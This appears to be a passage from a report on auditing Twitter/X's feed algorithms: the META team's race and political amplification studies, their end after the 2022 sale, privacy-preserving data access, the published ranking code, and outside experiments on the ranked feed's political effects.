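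2. A county's Twitter users may differ from its residents. The census counts everyone, and the researchers did not adjust for which residents used Twitter.
3. A pattern among counties may not hold for the people in them. A county with many Black residents could have many amplified users, none of them Black.
4. Counties with different racial make-ups differ in other ways. Cities may have more events to tweet about, for example, and the researchers did not control for whether a county was urban or rural.

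The third problem would remain even if the data on location and population were perfect. In this invented example, both counties have the same number of users:

| | Black users amplified | White users amplified | All users amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A (20% Black) | 40% | 50% | 48% |
| County B (60% Black) | 50% | 65% | 56% |

White users do better in both counties, but the county with more Black users has more amplified users overall. Someone who saw only the last column could conclude that the timeline favoured Black authors.

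The missing data were also unevenly spread. The team could not assign any users to 120 of the 3,219 counties, and 102 of those 120 were in the half with the smaller White share.

The audit counted only views on ranked timelines and, unlike the political study, did not compare them with a chronological feed, so better data on race would not have shown whether ranking caused a difference. An author whose followers rarely open Twitter would score poorly on the audit's measure even if the ranking treated all authors the same.

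Belli and colleagues released their county data so that others could extend the analysis, but they reported no change to the timeline. The paper came out in November 2022, the same month META's staff lost their jobs.

### Auditing without demographic data

In the county audit, Belli and colleagues describe a conflict between privacy and the search for bias. The best way to prevent misuse of data on people's race is never to collect it, but that rules out the best way to measure racial bias.

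Each substitute META used for demographic data changed what was measured. Keywords show how a model treats certain words, which is only loosely related to how it treats a group. A gay user who never writes "gay" doesn't count towards the result for that word. For the 2021 RecSys Challenge, which succeeded the contest whose dataset Ktena had helped to prepare, Belli, Tejani and colleagues used popularity instead of demographic data (*The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset*, 2021). They divided tweet authors into five groups by number of followers and averaged each entry's accuracy across the groups, so an entry that worked well only for popular authors scored lower. A recommender system could do well on this test and still treat racial groups differently.

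Surveys are a more direct solution. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) uses X posts linked to people who answered YouGov surveys. The researchers can't release the linked data publicly, so their results are harder for others to check.

Twitter could have asked a sample of its users about their race, then compared the reach of their tweets on ranked and chronological feeds. This would have addressed the two main weaknesses of the county audit, although users willing to answer might differ from those who were not.

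## After the 2022 sale: the team's end and research from outside

Elon Musk signed a deal to buy Twitter in April 2022 and completed the purchase, for $44 billion, on 27 October. In the months between, META had to put work on hold. Another research team, which studied the health of conversation on the platform, shrank from 15 full-time staff to two, according to Platformer's *How a Twitter plan to counter extremism fell apart*. Some employees said colleagues had been told to set aside projects on extremism and concentrate on bots and spam, according to The Verge's *Twitter had a new plan to fight extremism*.

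In October, with the sale about to close, META's researchers rushed to post studies on arXiv, a server where scientists share papers before peer review. Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) reported that Twitter laid off about half of its 7,500 staff on Friday 4 November, and that Musk said he had no choice. Kristian Lum, a researcher on the team, tweeted that the company had dismissed all of META "minus one". The exception was probably Luca Belli, who resigned later that month. He had co-founded META and led its research, according to Tech Policy Press' *Luca Belli*.

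There is little evidence that the dismissals were a judgment on META's findings. Twitter also cut its entire human rights team, and Gizmodo noted reports that Musk wanted up to $1 billion a year in infrastructure savings on top of the layoffs. Still, Twitter kept half its staff and almost none of its algorithm auditors, which shows how little it valued the audits.

META had been planning a dashboard of party amplification, which might have been more useful than another paper because Twitter kept changing the ranking after Ktena and her co-authors measured its effects in 2020. Regular measurements could have shown whether the right's advantage grew, shrank or disappeared, and perhaps which changes to the ranking affected it.

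The team also left papers that nobody could revise. Peer reviewers often ask for new analyses, and the people who could have run them no longer had access to the data. For the audit of race and the Home timeline, Belli and colleagues released a table of 3,099 counties with 121 columns. Only two columns came from Twitter: each county's share of amplified users and its share of all US users. Anyone can use the table to study other racial groups or compare rural and urban counties, but nobody outside can change the definition of an amplified user. Nor can they extend the study beyond nine days of tweets to see whether small differences in visibility compound over time, which Belli and colleagues list as a question they do not begin to answer.

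### The data access that Twitter had promised

When Twitter announced the results of the political study in October 2021, it offered aggregated data to researchers who asked. It also said it was finalising a partnership that would let outsiders reproduce such work without exposing users' private information. In 2022, it announced the partnership with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source privacy software, and conceded that the aggregated data had limited other researchers' ability to replicate the study. They could check the final sums, but they couldn't, for example, split the audience by political leaning.

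Under the plan, OpenMined and META would first replicate the amplification study on synthetic data, invented records that resemble the real ones. Twitter hoped to share the real data afterwards. In *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency*, OpenMined described META as the driving force and cautioned that the technology still needed testing in realistic conditions.

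OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data they never see:

1. The company loads its data onto a server that it controls.
2. The researcher receives mock data with the same structure and uses it to write and test the analysis.
3. The researcher submits the code, and the company decides whether to run it on the real data.
4. The researcher gets back only the results. The software can add random noise to them so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person, a technique called differential privacy.

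The plan gained government support in September 2022, when the leaders of New Zealand and France announced a project to develop tools of this kind, with New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter as partners. The project was part of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against online extremist content, begun after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand.

META lost its staff about six weeks later. Markus Luczak-Roesch, an information systems researcher in Wellington, wrote that the team New Zealand had planned to work with had disappeared and that the work was unlikely to happen. The NZ Herald quoted his article and a more hopeful official, who said contacts at Twitter had affirmed the company's support for the Call.

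Luczak-Roesch seems to have been right about Twitter, though the project survived. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, the project's first phase ended in November 2023, after OpenMined had installed the software at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion and four outside researchers had run queries there. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, mention a similar collaboration with Twitter in the same phase but report no results. Twitter's part most likely stopped before any outsider could study its data, and the partnership seems to have produced no replication of the amplification study.

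The technology worked at the other two companies, so it was not the main obstacle. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reported that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations and that LinkedIn spread recommendations more evenly. The researchers also found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. But the companies could reject any question they disliked. Beers and Toner therefore argue that privacy software needs to be backed by a law requiring companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

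### Prices and legal rights

Twitter also restricted researchers' existing access to data. For more than a decade, they had collected tweets mostly for free through its API, an interface that lets other software request data from the platform. In *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*, Bastos describes how Twitter's APIs, including one for academics, made the platform an open resource for research.

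In February 2023, after Twitter said it would start charging, a public health researcher warned of "a loss of knowledge for the world" (Allem (2023), in *One scientist breaks down how Twitter’s decision to start charging money*). By April, quoted prices had reached $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023). In May, Twitter told academics to pay $42,000 a month, about half a million dollars a year, or delete the data they held, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Demands Academics Who Won’t Pay $42k/Month Delete Any Twitter Data* (2023). Unlike a price rise, deletion stops researchers from rechecking work they have already published.

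Outsiders had never been able to repeat the amplification study using the API, because it provided tweets and account information but no record of which users had seen which tweets on which kind of feed. The new prices mainly hurt research on what people post and how it spreads.

Within days of the layoffs, researchers at New York University argued in an article in The Hill, *Musk’s Twitter Shake-Up Could Deliver a Critical Blow to Social Media Research*, that only mandated access would let the public learn what Musk's changes did to society. The European Union already had such a law, the Digital Services Act. Article 40 gives eligible researchers access to large platforms' public data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission chose Belli as one of the experts to help with the detailed rules on access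 to internal data, which took effect in October 2025.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, the first fine under the Act. One reason was that X had obstructed access to public data, partly through terms of service that banned eligible researchers from scraping it (collecting it automatically from the site). The rules on internal data could eventually matter more for questions like Ktena's, because they might cover records of what users saw. But they don't require a platform to keep a random group of users on a chronological feed, and without such a group the records would be much harder to interpret.

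### Reading the published code

Musk called transparency "the key to trust" and wanted Twitter to publish its recommendation code. There is a good argument for this, because anyone can read published code without asking permission. By contrast, several of Twitter's departments had to approve the amplification study before the researchers could submit it, and readers had to trust the company's figures.

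Twitter released much of the code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, concluded that it was an engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most large platforms use. META had left open how much weight the ranking put on each predicted action. The documentation accompanying the code gave those weights, including 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

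In the earlier example, two tweets tied when likes and replies had equal weight. With Twitter's weights, the tweet likelier to draw replies and the one likelier to draw likes score

$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 13.5 \times 0.04 = 0.55 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times 0.05 + 13.5 \times 0.01 = 0.16$$

Twitter's ranking weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like, which strongly favored tweets that provoke replies. This fits the suggestion that hostile replies helped to spread conservative politicians' tweets, although the weights date from 2023 and the study from 2020. The ratio also exaggerates the effect of replies, because they are much rarer than likes. Twitter's engineers explained that they had originally set the weights so that each action would contribute about equally to the average score.

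The percentages in this example are invented, and the published code isn't enough to calculate real ones. In the working system, a neural network produces them using millions of numbers learned from users' past engagement. Twitter didn't publish the trained ranking model or the data. To work out which party gained, even someone with the model would need to know whom each user follows and what was available to show them. Readers also can't confirm that the company is running the code it published, or that it hasn't since changed the weights.

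The code contained labels that marked authors as Democrats, Republicans or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and soon removed them. Readers of the code learned that the company collected statistics by party, but they could not see the results.

In January 2026 X published the code of a rebuilt system, which relies on a neural network adapted from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. The engineers had removed the hand-designed features, and the network instead learns what is relevant from users' engagement histories. The code probably reveals less about politics than the 2023 release did, since more of the system's behaviour depends on what the network has learned.

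Code is most useful for explaining an effect that someone has already measured, as Twitter's researchers had done with the holdback experiment.

### An experiment without X's cooperation

In 2023, X still let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and four economists used this choice to run an experiment. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. They registered the experiment publicly in advance and got approval from a university ethics committee; Twitter's researchers had done neither. Of the 6,043 people assigned a feed, 4,965 completed the final survey.

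Of these people, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 had been using the ranked feed, which was the default. The researchers analysed the two groups separately so they could estimate the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with similar users who stayed on the same feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
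|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considering the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off are. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the view of the Trump investigations runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. An index of all the questions on policy and current events is better evidence, because it guards against picking out a few chance results. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative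 direction, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21, which is a small shift but took place over only seven weeks.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with, or how much more warmly they felt towards their own side than the other. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

To see what the algorithm showed people, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, but ranking raised their share less, from 32.0% to 33.0%. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the ranked one. The share from political activists was 21.5%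 in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the ranked one.

Conservative material rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' feeds when the feed was ranked, and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents. These figures suggest that the right's advantage is not just a by-product of ranking mostly giving people more of what they already agree with. If it were, Democrats should have seen relatively less conservative material on the ranked feed. Posts by activists fit that explanation better, since the algorithm favoured those on the user's own side.

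### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. A user sees posts by a conservative activist on the ranked feed, follows the account, and keeps seeing its posts after switching back to the chronological feed.

They tested part of this by checking which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Because of their new follows, the share of posts by conservative accounts in a chronological feed would be 9 percentage points higher for them than for people who had never switched. People who had switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

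This may help explain a well-known null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. This changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 7/31* described the findings of the wider project as complicated and disputed. If users had already followed the accounts that the algorithm had shown them, the experiment would have come too late to measure the algorithm's influence, and would have tested only whether removing it undoes its effects.

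The explanation is plausible, but the X experiment does not prove it. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred the persistence from two different groups of people, who may respond differently. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and the users who had done so were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such characteristics, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for personality. Facebook and Instagram also carry different content from X, so their algorithms may have had less political effect.

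Working without X also had drawbacks. For most participants, the researchers had to rely on self-reports, and 85% said they had stayed on the assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check the participants who had the browser extension, and 89% of them were on the right feed. X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without the researchers knowing. The results also describe one platform in one summer, under an owner whose preferences may have mattered, and they may not apply to people who rarely use X.

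Even so, the experiment measured people's opinions, whereas Twitter's study of millions of accounts had covered only exposure.

Outsiders can study exposure without recruiting anyone. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 automated accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 US presidential election and recorded the posts in their ranked feeds. Accounts designed to look left-wing or right-wing saw more from their own side and less from the other. New accounts saw a feed that leaned right before they had shown the algorithm any political preferences. This method lets researchers control whom each account follows and requires no private data. But an automated account doesn't pause over a post or get into an argument as a person would, so its feed may differ from that of a real user who follows the same people.
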